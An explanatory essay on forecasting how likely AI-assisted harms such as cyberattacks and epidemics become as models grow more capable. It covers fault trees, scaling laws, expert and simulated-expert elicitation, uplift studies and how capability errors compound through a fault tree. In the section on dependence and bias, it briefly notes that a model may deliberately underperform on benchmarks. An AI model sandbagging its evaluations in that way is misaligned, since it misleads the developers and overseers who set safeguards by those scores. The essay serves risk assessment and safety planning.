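# Forecasting Harm Probabilities for the Next Generation of AI Models

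## What is forecast, and why before the model exists

A quantitative risk model for artificial intelligence (AI) estimates how likely a particular harm is, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, by splitting the harm into steps and giving each step a probability. Some of those probabilities depend on the ability of the AI model that the attacker uses. A more capable model makes them out of date, but no one can test that model until a developer has trained it. Forecasters therefore estimate the new probabilities from the computing power planned for the model, the record of earlier models, and the judgement of specialists. Their methods work best when ability grows smoothly, which it sometimes doesn't. A task that one model failed may be routine for the next, and several probabilities based on the earlier failures can then be wrong at once.

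### Fault trees

Many of these risk models are based on the fault tree, a diagram that Bell Laboratories developed in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes how an analyst works backwards from one unwanted outcome, called the top event. The analyst identifies which events would have to combine to produce it, then does the same for each of those events until reaching basic events, which are simple enough to assign a probability directly. Gates connect the levels of the tree. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all of the gate's inputs occur, while the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one does.

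Suppose the top event is the theft of jewellery from a safe in a house. The thief has to get into the house AND open the safe. To get in, the thief can pick the front-door lock OR force a window. Say the thief has a 20% chance of picking the lock, a 10% chance of forcing the window and a 10% chance of opening the safe.

The OR gate is easiest to work out from its failures. Both ways in fail with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the thief gets in with probability 0.28. The AND gate multiplies: 0.28 × 0.10 = 0.028, or a little under 3%. With more events the pattern is the same:

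OR: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…
AND: p₁ × p₂ × …

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) builds its models of AI-assisted cyberattacks from these two formulas. The OR formula assumes independence, meaning that the failure of one route does not change the probability that the other succeeds. The AND formula does not need that assumption if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, which is how the paper defines them.

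NASA warns that a fault tree contains only the routes its author thought realistic. The example leaves out a thief who talks the owner into opening the safe. This is a gap for AI forecasts because a new model may make possible a route that nobody included in the tree.

### Probabilities that depend on the model

Suppose a more skilled thief tries the same house, with every chance doubled: 40% for the lock, 20% for the window and 20% for the safe. The chance of getting in becomes 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52, and the chance of the theft becomes 0.52 × 0.20 = 0.104. The probability of each basic event doubled, but the probability of the top event rose nearly fourfold because skill affects all three basic events.

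An AI model's capability corresponds to the thief's skill. A capability-conditioned probability is the probability of a basic event given a model with a stated ability, such as the probability that a criminal group writes working malware if it has a model that can solve coding problems up to a certain difficulty. Murray and colleagues get these probabilities from panels of experts. They don't estimate AI's effect on steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time without it, because these steps hardly depend on the model.

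Engineers encountered the problem of shared causes long before AI. One manufacturing defect, for example, can make two identical valves fail together, even if one is there as a backup. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in language models, the AI systems that read and write text. A model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Most current risk models nevertheless treat such steps as independent, which they call rarely justified. Accounting for the connections is laborious because somebody has to estimate one for each pair of probabilities, and five probabilities make ten pairs while ten make forty-five.

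Part of this difficulty goes away for a model that already exists, because its ability is roughly known and the analyst can look up each step's probability at that ability. For a future model, the analyst has to guess the ability and use that same guess for every step that depends on it. If the guess is too low, all of those steps will look harder than they are.

Capability is also only one part of risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that capability scores are inputs to a risk model rather than its output. A full calculation also needs the number of people who attempt the attack, how often each one tries, and how much damage a successful attack does. The forecasts discussed here hold the number of attempts and the strength of safeguards fixed, so that any change in probability comes from the model's capability alone.

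### A chain of three forecasts

Nobody can read the chance that a future model will help with a given step straight off a trend line. Forecasters get there by a chain:

1. from training inputs or release date to a capability score;
2. from the capability score to success on tasks;
3. from success on tasks to the probability of a step in a real harm.

**Inputs to capability.** The best-understood training input is compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) gives a common approximation, 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. More compute lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The loss would be zero if the model always gave the correct token a probability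 of 100%.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for this improvement. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who, as *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) recounts, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became, since no reader can predict every next word. The other two terms shrink as the model and the text grow. *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) lists the fitted constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of text has a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.16 + 0.28 = 2.13. Making both the model and the text ten times larger takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the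 predicted loss to 1.91, so the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 12% to about 15%.

The formula's prediction is precise, but we can't use it to tell whether the second model can write malware. Forecasters therefore usually predict a capability score instead, a single number, written θ, that they estimate from benchmarks. A benchmark is a standardized set of tasks on which researchers can compare many models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on one scale using 38 benchmarks. The March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60, and GPT-5, at a high setting, scores 2.65. The score of the best models available at the time rose by about 0.55 a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

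A forecaster who extends that line assumes that whatever drove it will continue at the same pace. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, also fit straight lines to capability, against either release date or the logarithm of compute. They use release date as a stand-in for the combined effect of growing compute and better algorithms, partly because the compute used for most leading models is no longer public.

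A second assumption is that one number can summarize a model's abilities, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a software benchmark than their overall scores implied and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Such an error matters a good deal if the harm being forecast requires a skill in which the model is unusually strong.

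**Capability to tasks.** The usual bridge from a capability score to success on a task is an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the chance of success. The capability threshold b is the score at which that chance is one half, and the slope a sets how quickly the chance rises with the score around b. The table uses an invented task with b = 3 and three scores spaced 0.55 apart. Each gap is about a year of progress on the scale of Ho and colleagues.

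| Capability score θ | Chance of success, a = 4 | Chance of success, a = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 3% | below 0.001% |
| 2.65 | 20% | 0.09% |
| 3.20 | 69% | 98% |

With the gentle slope, a forecaster at 2.65 has seen the success rate climb from 3% to 20% and can reasonably expect it to keep rising. With the steep slope, the same forecaster has seen almost only failures, and success becomes near-certain within one more year, which is a sharp transition. The curves in both columns are equally regular, since both are straight lines on the logit scale, the logarithm of the odds ln(p/(1 − p)). Someone who knew a and b could have predicted either.

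This link assumes that the forecaster can estimate the slope and the threshold from models that are still well below the threshold. That is difficult because the curve is flat there, and a wide range of values fits the data about equally well. Ho and colleagues had this problem with the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet done well, and suspect that their method makes those benchmarks look harder than they are. If so, models will succeed earlier than predicted, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

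**Tasks to harm.** Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a known answer. In a real attack, the victim has defences, the criminal's competence is uncertain, and nobody has confirmed that each step can be done. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues argue that better benchmark results do not translate directly into harm. The last link therefore assumes that the tasks require the skills the real step needs, that experts can judge how much those skills help, and that the relation between task performance and harm will hold for a model unlike any the experts have used. Murray and colleagues ask their panels to imagine a model that solves a given task more than nine times out of ten, solves the easier ones too and mostly fails at anything harder, although real models seldom fit this pattern so neatly.

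### What makes a new generation

Version numbers are a poor guide to how far ahead a forecast must reach. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of models, found that Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released on November 18, 2026, was slightly more intelligent than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. For risk forecasting, a generation is better understood as a substantial change in what goes into the model, whether more training compute, new training methods, more compute at answer time, or some mix of these.

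After training a model on text, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The compute for this stage grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). This stage has its own scaling laws. Khatri and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a training run and closely predicted the result at 100,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise found extrapolation highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, though less steady in coding and planning. But a doubling is much smaller than the increase from o1 to o3. Each curve also applies only to the training recipe it was fitted to. When Khatri and colleagues raised the numerical precision of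 the model's final layer, the pass rate at which training would level off rose from 52% to 61%, a change that a forecast fitted to the old recipe would have missed.

Answer-time compute is the computation a finished model uses to answer a question, such as writing out long reasoning before it replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes scaling it up as widespread among developers. Pimpale and colleagues leave both answer-time compute and reinforcement learning out of their measure of compute, and say that their forecasts may be too low as a result. Forecasts based on release date account for such improvements only to the extent that they arrive at a steady rate.

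Benchmark scores can jump sharply within a year. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was scoring below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, in early 2026. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on a revised version of that tier the same year. Two scores cannot show whether the underlying curve was steep or the models were simply far apart, but someone who had planned around the lower score would be equally surprised either way.

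### Why the number has to come early

A developer can run a finished model through a benchmark fairly quickly, but preparing for a bad result takes longer. Anyone who copies the file containing a trained model's parameters has the model, so protection against theft has to be working on the day training ends. The developer also needs time to build safeguards that block dangerous requests and to have people try to break them. The result may also affect release plans, because a company can withdraw an online service but cannot recall published parameters. If the developer's first warning comes from the test, it has to choose between holding back an expensive finished model and releasing it with protections designed for a weaker one.

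The risk analysis is slow too. Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts who know both AI and the field in question, and such experts are scarce. The most informative tests, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help, are expensive and apply only to the model tested. By the time the results are in, a newer model may matter more.

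Early forecasts can be useful without being exact. Engineers routinely draw fault trees for machines that exist only as designs, and NASA advises them to use data from similar equipment to put bounds on the probabilities they don't know. An AI developer can similarly use data from earlier models to estimate a range, which may be enough to decide which protections to start building. But earlier models are a weaker guide than similar equipment, because a developer trains a new model in the hope that it will do things its predecessor could not, while a valve in a new spacecraft should behave much like the valve in the old one.

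## Expert judgement: turning benchmark scores into harm probabilities

The forecast from task success to the probability that a step in a real attack succeeds has the least data of the three in the chain. SaferAI, the research organization where Murray and colleagues developed their methodology, therefore uses expert elicitation, a structured way to obtain probabilities from specialists. Its researchers describe a series of increasingly capable hypothetical models and ask how likely an attacker would be to succeed with each one. When a real model appears, an analyst identifies where it falls in the series and uses the corresponding probability.

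### The SaferAI method

Murray and colleagues begin by choosing a key risk indicator, a measurable result from which they can infer a probability in the risk model. Reports of real incidents could be used, but they judge that too few involve AI, so they rely on benchmarks. They look for a benchmark that the best models are still far from solving, that other researchers take seriously, and whose tasks resemble the step they are estimating. They also require a fixed scoring rule, because if a second AI model graded the answers, replacing that model would change what every score meant.

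For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) considers two dozen benchmarks and keeps two. Cybench has 40 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a purpose-built program to find a hidden piece of text. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from schemes that pay outsiders to report them. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive a person, so for a step such as phishing, the experts have to guess at that ability from the model's technical skills.

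Next, the researchers ordered the tasks by difficulty. Cybench includes a rough measure, the time the fastest human team needed for each task. BountyBench has nothing as reliable, so they had a language model rank its tasks in four different ways (one was to repeatedly pick the easiest remaining task), merged the four lists, and compared part of the result with a cybersecurity expert's ranking. They then chose about five tasks from the ordered list, spread from easy to hard, each representing a capability level.

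For each level, the experts then estimate how likely the step is to succeed if that level's task is the hardest the model can solve. "Can solve" again means succeeding more than nine times out of ten. This demanding standard places a model that solves a task half the time at a lower level, even though a criminal who can try again may find that model very useful. The researchers also encourage the experts to consider what else such a model could probably do, since attacking a company takes more than solving one benchmark task.

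Each answer consists of four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts answer alone, meet as a group to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings about their reasons, and then answer again. They don't have to agree; the researchers combine the second answers mathematically.

Interpolation provides probabilities for models that fall between levels. If the panel estimates 40% at one level and 60% at the next, a model halfway between them gets about 50%.

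The last stage is Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. SaferAI's cyber models multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. If AI increases the number of attackers by 20%, the attempts per attacker by 25%, and the chance of success by 60%, the expected damage rises by a factor of 1.2 × 1.25 × 1.6 = 2.4. In each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert thought plausible, and calculates the annual damage. Each run uses only one expert's estimates because mixing a pessimist's with an optimist's would hide how far apart their totals are.

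### A trial on one step

SaferAI first tried the idea on a single step. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) examines how likely a cybercrime group would be to develop and deploy working malware after getting into a large company's systems with targeted phishing emails. Professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%.

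Nine experts came to a two-hour online workshop and worked in two separate groups. Two of them left after an hour, and the researchers discarded the answers of two others who had misread the question, so the figures for the three hardest tasks come from only five people's estimates. The table gives each group's average after discussion, calculated from the published individual answers.

| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
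|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Combining the groups, Murray and colleagues estimate that the models of early 2025 raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

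That last range is wide mostly because the groups disagreed. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, and that a model able to solve the harder tasks would make up for it. Group B thought that isolated puzzles reveal little about real malware development, where many problems interact, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. One member of Group B admitted they could not do the fourth task in four hours but still estimated only 33%. Both groups saw the same evidence, so more puzzles of the same kind would not have resolved their disagreement.

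Some of the gap may also come from the workshop itself. On the last task, the experts' answers before discussion already ranged from 65% to 75% in Group A and from 37% to 38% in Group B, but by then each group had held four discussions among the same few people. One member of Group B wrote that these discussions had shifted their attention from whether a task was hard to whether it resembled a real network. In a different group, that person might have given a higher number.

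### Nine models of cyberattack

By December 2025 Murray and colleagues had built nine complete risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They first used crime statistics and past cases to estimate what each risk would be without AI, and had specialists review the figures. The team tested whether such a review catches mistakes by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

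Estimating the effect of AI took much more work. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine covered a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Even for this one scenario, each expert had to give 50 estimates per round, covering ten factors at five levels. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used simulated experts, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five security specialists with different backgrounds. A human expert then looked through the results for implausible values.

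Murray and colleagues report the risk at two levels of AI capability. The first is the best performance they had results for in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and an OpenAI system solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The second is saturation, where a model reliably solves every task in both benchmarks. At the first level, AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. At saturation, the estimates were significantly higher still. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, while in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

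In the two remaining scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the then-current models appeared to lower the risk. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible, but the result is partly an artefact of the shape of the estimates. The ranges for the risk without AI often included a small chance of very large values, which pulled the average up. The simulated experts tended to give narrower, more symmetric ranges, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

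For attacks on large infrastructure, such as power or water facilities, the simulated experts expected the probability of harm to jump only at the highest benchmark levels. They repeatedly wrote that current AI could not yet help much with sophisticated break-ins, but that a model able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks probably could. Extrapolating from the lower levels would have missed this jump.

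Both human and simulated experts assessed the ransomware scenario, which gives some idea of how far to trust the simulated ones. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also estimated a larger increase in total risk at both capability levels, in places by more than a factor of ten. If the human experts are closer to the truth, the other eight models probably underestimate the risk.

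As the tasks got harder, the human experts also disagreed more about quantities, but their probabilities were about as spread out for the hardest task as for the easiest. Murray and colleagues point out that a probability cannot go above 100%, which may have limited the spread, while a number of attackers has no such limit. The limit does not guarantee agreement, however. In the earlier workshop, the gap between the groups' probabilities grew from one percentage point to 34. Disagreement on the hardest tasks is a problem for forecasters because those tasks stand for future models. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet.

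### Dependence, bias and missing outcomes

Risk modellers often object that the steps of an attack are not independent. Murray and colleagues reply that they condition each step on the one before it and on the benchmark result. This accounts for a better model affecting several steps at once, but it misses other connections. For example, an attack that usually works should attract more criminals, but Murray and colleagues leave this link out to keep the calculation manageable.

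They also acknowledge a more serious shared cause. The benchmark score itself may be too low, either because the model deliberately underperforms or because testers don't use enough tools, prompting, attempts and computing budget to bring out what it can do. Every probability that depends on the score would then be too low, and they expect this uncertainty would outweigh all the others if they included it. The next section covers how such an error passes through a fault tree.

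The experts may also be biased. To guard against this, the researchers used several experts, two rounds, practice exercises, and experienced forecasters who questioned the reasoning. This worked better for some experts than for others. Experts should be less certain when their estimates are far from the group's, so the researchers checked whether they gave wider ranges in those cases. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with an average of 0.38.

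The order of the questions may also bias the estimates. Some participants in the first workshop felt inclined to raise their estimate with every task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. In the ransomware study, the simulated experts sometimes gave a harder task a lower number, whereas the human panel's total risk rose steadily. Murray and colleagues suggest that the human experts may have answered this way because they saw all the tasks at once. The smooth curves that make interpolation look safe could therefore partly reflect how the researchers presented the questions.

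Nobody can check the estimates against what happened, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Murray and colleagues accept it, and note that two panels can agree and both be wrong. They argue that errors in numerical estimates can at least be visible, because if a risk model predicts ten times the damage and the damage doesn't change, something in the model needs correcting. One of their risk models predicts a large rise in ransomware attempts per criminal group once AI models saturate BountyBench, which security companies should be able to see in their records. But AI and cybercrime are both changing quickly, so it would be hard to attribute a rise to one level of capability. The researchers would therefore prefer to publish predictions before an uplift study, a trial that compares how well people do a task with and without AI.

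The non-profit Active Site has already run a trial of this kind, giving 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and the others also had the language models of mid-2025. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would finish all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Thirty of the 77 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were specialists in biosecurity or virology.

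| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the two groups of novices were about the same size, there were roughly five successes without AI and four with it. Numbers that small cannot rule out a modest benefit, but they do show that the forecast of 27%, or about 20 successes, was far too high. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the least accurate forecasts, although Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between their groups of forecasters are noisy.

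The result applies to novices and to models now well out of date. But the forecasters, like SaferAI's panels, were estimating how much a model helps a person based on what it can do, and most of them overestimated.

### Predicting uplift from measured uplift

One alternative is to rely less on opinion and predict the results of uplift studies from benchmark scores. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define uplift as a ratio, U: people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. In the Active Site trial, U was 5.2/6.6, or about 0.8. They propose fitting a regression to past studies:

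U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is the change in uplift associated with one more point on that benchmark. An analyst could put a new model's scores into the formula within a day, and run a new human study only as a spot check or if the predicted uplift was worryingly high.

Nobody has fitted the formula yet, and there is little data to fit it to. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published ratios, between 0.94 and 2.5, for four tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 has a ratio of 2.5 for drafting plans to acquire biological weapons and 1.82 for reconstructing a virus. Its benchmark scores were the same in both cases, so each task needs its own regression, and no task has more than four ratios.

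The proposal is also meant for minor new versions of a model, which are likely to resemble the ones in the data. Another difficulty is that the ratio divides by zero when a sudden new capability lets some people do a task that none could do without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues sensibly treat an infinite ratio as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny, but a straight-line formula fitted to ordinary ratios will never predict one.

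### Language models as the experts

Forecasters can easily consult simulated experts again whenever a new model appears, so the accuracy of these experts matters. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested them first on questions with known answers. They showed a panel of five simulated specialists the scores of various AI systems on a cybersecurity benchmark, hid one system's score, and asked the panel to estimate it. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 playing the specialists, the correlation between estimated and true scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.98 on three benchmarks. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other systems.

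This is less encouraging for forecasting because most of the accuracy came from the names of the systems, and a model that nobody has trained yet has no reputation for the panel to draw on. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld both the names and the benchmark descriptions, the correlation turned negative on two of the three benchmarks. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden system was better than every system the panel could see, as a new generation usually is.

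They also repeated SaferAI's first workshop with simulated experts. GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5 points from Group A's, while the two human groups were nearly 17 points apart. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were about 13 points higher than Group A's. The simulated panels were therefore closer to one human group than the other, but the comparison doesn't show whether that group was more accurate.

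The written reasons also helped Lorenz and Fritz find and fix a misread question. In the ransomware scenario, both simulated panels estimated that ransom payments would be smaller with AI than without it. Most of the simulated experts had multiplied the typical payment of $550,000 by the 30% of victims who pay, when the question was only about those who do. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, and the gap largely closed. Rerunning it with a human panel would have required calling everyone back.

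However, agreement among simulated experts is weak evidence. Different characters played by the same language model gave answers that differed by 2.4 points on average before discussion and by only 0.5 afterwards. Even after discussion, switching to a different language model changed the answers by 4.4 points. SaferAI used a single language model for eight of its nine scenarios, so the narrow ranges for those eight probably understate the uncertainty.

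### Applying the estimates to a future model

An analyst can use the experts' answers without knowing exactly how capable the next model will be. Murray and colleagues set up their calculation to accept a probability for each capability level:

P(step succeeds) = sum over all levels of P(model is at the level) × P(step succeeds at that level)

In the first workshop, the average estimates across both groups were about 35%, 48% and 58% for the three hardest tasks. Suppose a forecaster gives the next model a 50% chance of stopping at the first of these tasks, 30% at the second and 20% at the hardest. The malware step then has a probability of 0.5 × 35% + 0.3 × 48% + 0.2 × 58%, or about 44%. The experts supply the percentages in advance, and the forecaster can change the weights as evidence about the new model comes in.

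Converting benchmark scores into harm probabilities stops working when models pass the benchmark's top level. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half in 2025, and by 2026 the best models could solve nearly all of it. Cybench then no longer met SaferAI's own condition that a key risk indicator should be far from solved. Two models that both solve everything get the same probability from the experts' answers, even if one is much more dangerous. BountyBench was further from solved at the start, and testers have since turned to simulations of complete attacks, but a new indicator requires a new panel of experts. Researchers have to convene it while models still seem far from the top level, or a model that reaches that level will arrive before the estimates do.

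AI can reach a benchmark score years before forecasters expect it to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to solve problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to do this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

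Anyone who had used both answers would have planned for a 0.3% risk for another five years, although the experts' estimate for a world with such a model was 1.5%. The model's early arrival shows that the forecast date was wrong, but it doesn't test the 1.5% estimate, which also depends on safeguards. In a related scenario, where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders.

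When Parry and colleagues surveyed their 77 forecasters, several months after o3's result met the condition, the median risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, not the 1.5% from the earlier conditional estimate, and it fell to 0.2% after the disappointing laboratory trial. This is not a direct test, because the panels were different and the later one answered a slightly broader question, but it suggests that experts may give a capability less weight once they have seen a model that has it. A forecaster who applies an old conditional estimate to a new model should ask the experts again if there is time.

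## Theory: how a capability forecast error passes through a fault tree

If a forecaster misjudges how capable a future model will be, every probability in the fault tree that depends on the model is wrong in the same direction. The effect on the top event depends mainly on the gates. An OR gate roughly averages the errors, while an AND gate multiplies them, so a misjudgement that halves the estimated chance of each of five steps makes the harm look 32 times less likely than it is.

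### From the score to the top event

Birnbaum importance is a standard measure in reliability engineering of how strongly a top event depends on one basic event. *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) defines it as the probability of the top event if the basic event happens, minus the probability if it doesn't. In the jewellery example, a thief who can open the safe succeeds 28% of the time and a thief who can't always fails, so opening the safe has an importance of 0.28. Picking the lock has an importance of only 0.09, because a thief who fails at it may still get in through the window.

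Each percentage point added to the chance of opening the safe therefore adds 0.28 points to the chance of theft. A change in the capability score θ moves all the basic events together. Its total effect is the sum, over the basic events, of the importance I multiplied by the steepness of that event's task-success curve:

dP/dθ = Σ Iᵢ × aᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

P is the probability of the top event, and aᵢ and pᵢ are the slope and current success rate of step i. The formula assumes that the steps are independent once θ is fixed, meaning that for a model with a known score, the outcome of one step doesn't change the probability that another succeeds.

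For an AND gate, logarithms give a simpler result. The logarithm of a product is a sum, ln P = Σ ln pᵢ, and differentiating it gives:

d ln P/dθ = Σ aᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The left side is the relative sensitivity, the proportional change in P for a small change in θ. Each step that depends on the model adds its slope times 1 − p, so a step that nearly always succeeds adds little and one that nearly always fails adds almost its full slope.

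For an OR gate whose routes are all unlikely, P is roughly the sum of the pᵢ, and the relative sensitivity becomes a weighted average:

d ln P/dθ ≈ Σ wᵢaᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where wᵢ = pᵢ/Σpⱼ

This average can't exceed the sensitivity of the most sensitive route, however many routes the tree contains. The likeliest routes have the most weight. Similarly, *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) proves that the Birnbaum measure is largest for the least reliable part when all parts must work, and for the most reliable part when any one of them is enough. In an attack, these parts correspond to the hardest step of an AND gate and the easiest route of an OR gate.

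An unlikely route can have almost no weight in a fault tree's total probability. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga, 2023) works through a tree for a failed seal in which one branch has a probability of about 10⁻⁶ and the other about 3 × 10⁻¹². If the smaller figure were too low by a factor of a thousand, the total would rise by only 0.3%, but if it were too low by a factor of a million, the total would quadruple. Errors that large are rare for seals, but a new AI model might make an impractical route practical, and the weights calculated for the old model would then be useless.

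### Five steps worked through

The table covers an attack with five steps joined by an AND gate, where each step has slope a = 1.5 and capability threshold b = 0. Its last two columns show the effect of raising the score by 0.1.

| Score θ | Each step succeeds | All five succeed (P) | P is multiplied by | Percentage points added to P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4.7% | 0.000024% | 2.04 | 0.000025 |
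| −1 | 18% | 0.02% | 1.83 | 0.017 |
| 0 | 50% | 3.1% | 1.43 | 1.4 |
| +1 | 82% | 37% | 1.14 | 5.0 |
| +2 | 95% | 78% | 1.03 | 2.6 |

If the forecast is θ = 0 but the true score could be 0.5 higher or lower, the forecast could be off by about eleven months at the pace of progress that Ho and colleagues measured. The chance of a single step succeeding would then lie between 32% and 68%, a factor of 2.1, which many analysts would accept. The chance of the whole attack succeeding would lie between 0.34% and 14%, a factor of 42, because the error compounds over five steps.

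The spread is wider for weaker models. Around θ = −2, the same error of 0.5 either way makes the highest estimate of P about 1,200 times the lowest. If the five steps were alternative routes joined by an OR gate, P would range from 11% to 39%, a factor of 3.6.

To find these ranges, an analyst should use the derivative to identify which steps matter, then recalculate the whole tree at the low and high scores. Derivatives measure sensitivity well when the model is smooth and its inputs move only slightly from a reference point (Antoniano-Villalobos, Borgonovo and Siriwardena, 2018, *Which parameters are important?*), but these ranges involve larger changes. In the five-step example, dP/dθ is 0.117 at θ = 0, and following that slope to θ = −0.5 gives a probability of about −3%, which is impossible.

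To find those steps, the analyst needs contributions that can be summed. Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001) designed their differential importance measure for this purpose because Birnbaum importances can't simply be summed over a group of events. The terms aᵢ(1 − pᵢ) can be used in the same way. If four steps succeed 95% of the time and a fifth succeeds 10% of the time, all with the same slope, the fifth accounts for 82% of the relative sensitivity, so more testing of the other four would do little to stabilize the forecast.

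Errors multiply in published risk models too. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) model a criminal attack on a company as a chain of steps, with a central estimate of 0.084 for the probability of success. They varied the probability of moving from the first machine to others on the network between 50% and 80%, and the probability of getting the data out between 70% and 95%. Together, these ranges move the overall probability from about 0.05 to about 0.12. The authors held the other steps fixed, although a better AI model would probably raise the probability of several of those too.

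### Relative and absolute instability

A forecast of P can be unstable in relative or absolute terms, and the two happen at different scores. The relative change is largest far below the threshold, where raising θ from −2 to −1 multiplies P by about 840, yet the attack still succeeds only once in 5,000 attempts. Raising θ from 0 to +1 multiplies P by just 12 but adds 33 percentage points.

With n equal steps, the absolute probability P = pⁿ changes fastest when p = n/(n + 1). Its rate of change with the score is n × a × pⁿ(1 − p), and as p rises, pⁿ grows while 1 − p shrinks. For five steps, the peak is at p = 83%, which the example reaches at a score of about 1.07, where P is about 0.40. A forecaster who ignores errors in the score until the top event becomes likely will therefore start checking for them when they already have about their largest effect on P.

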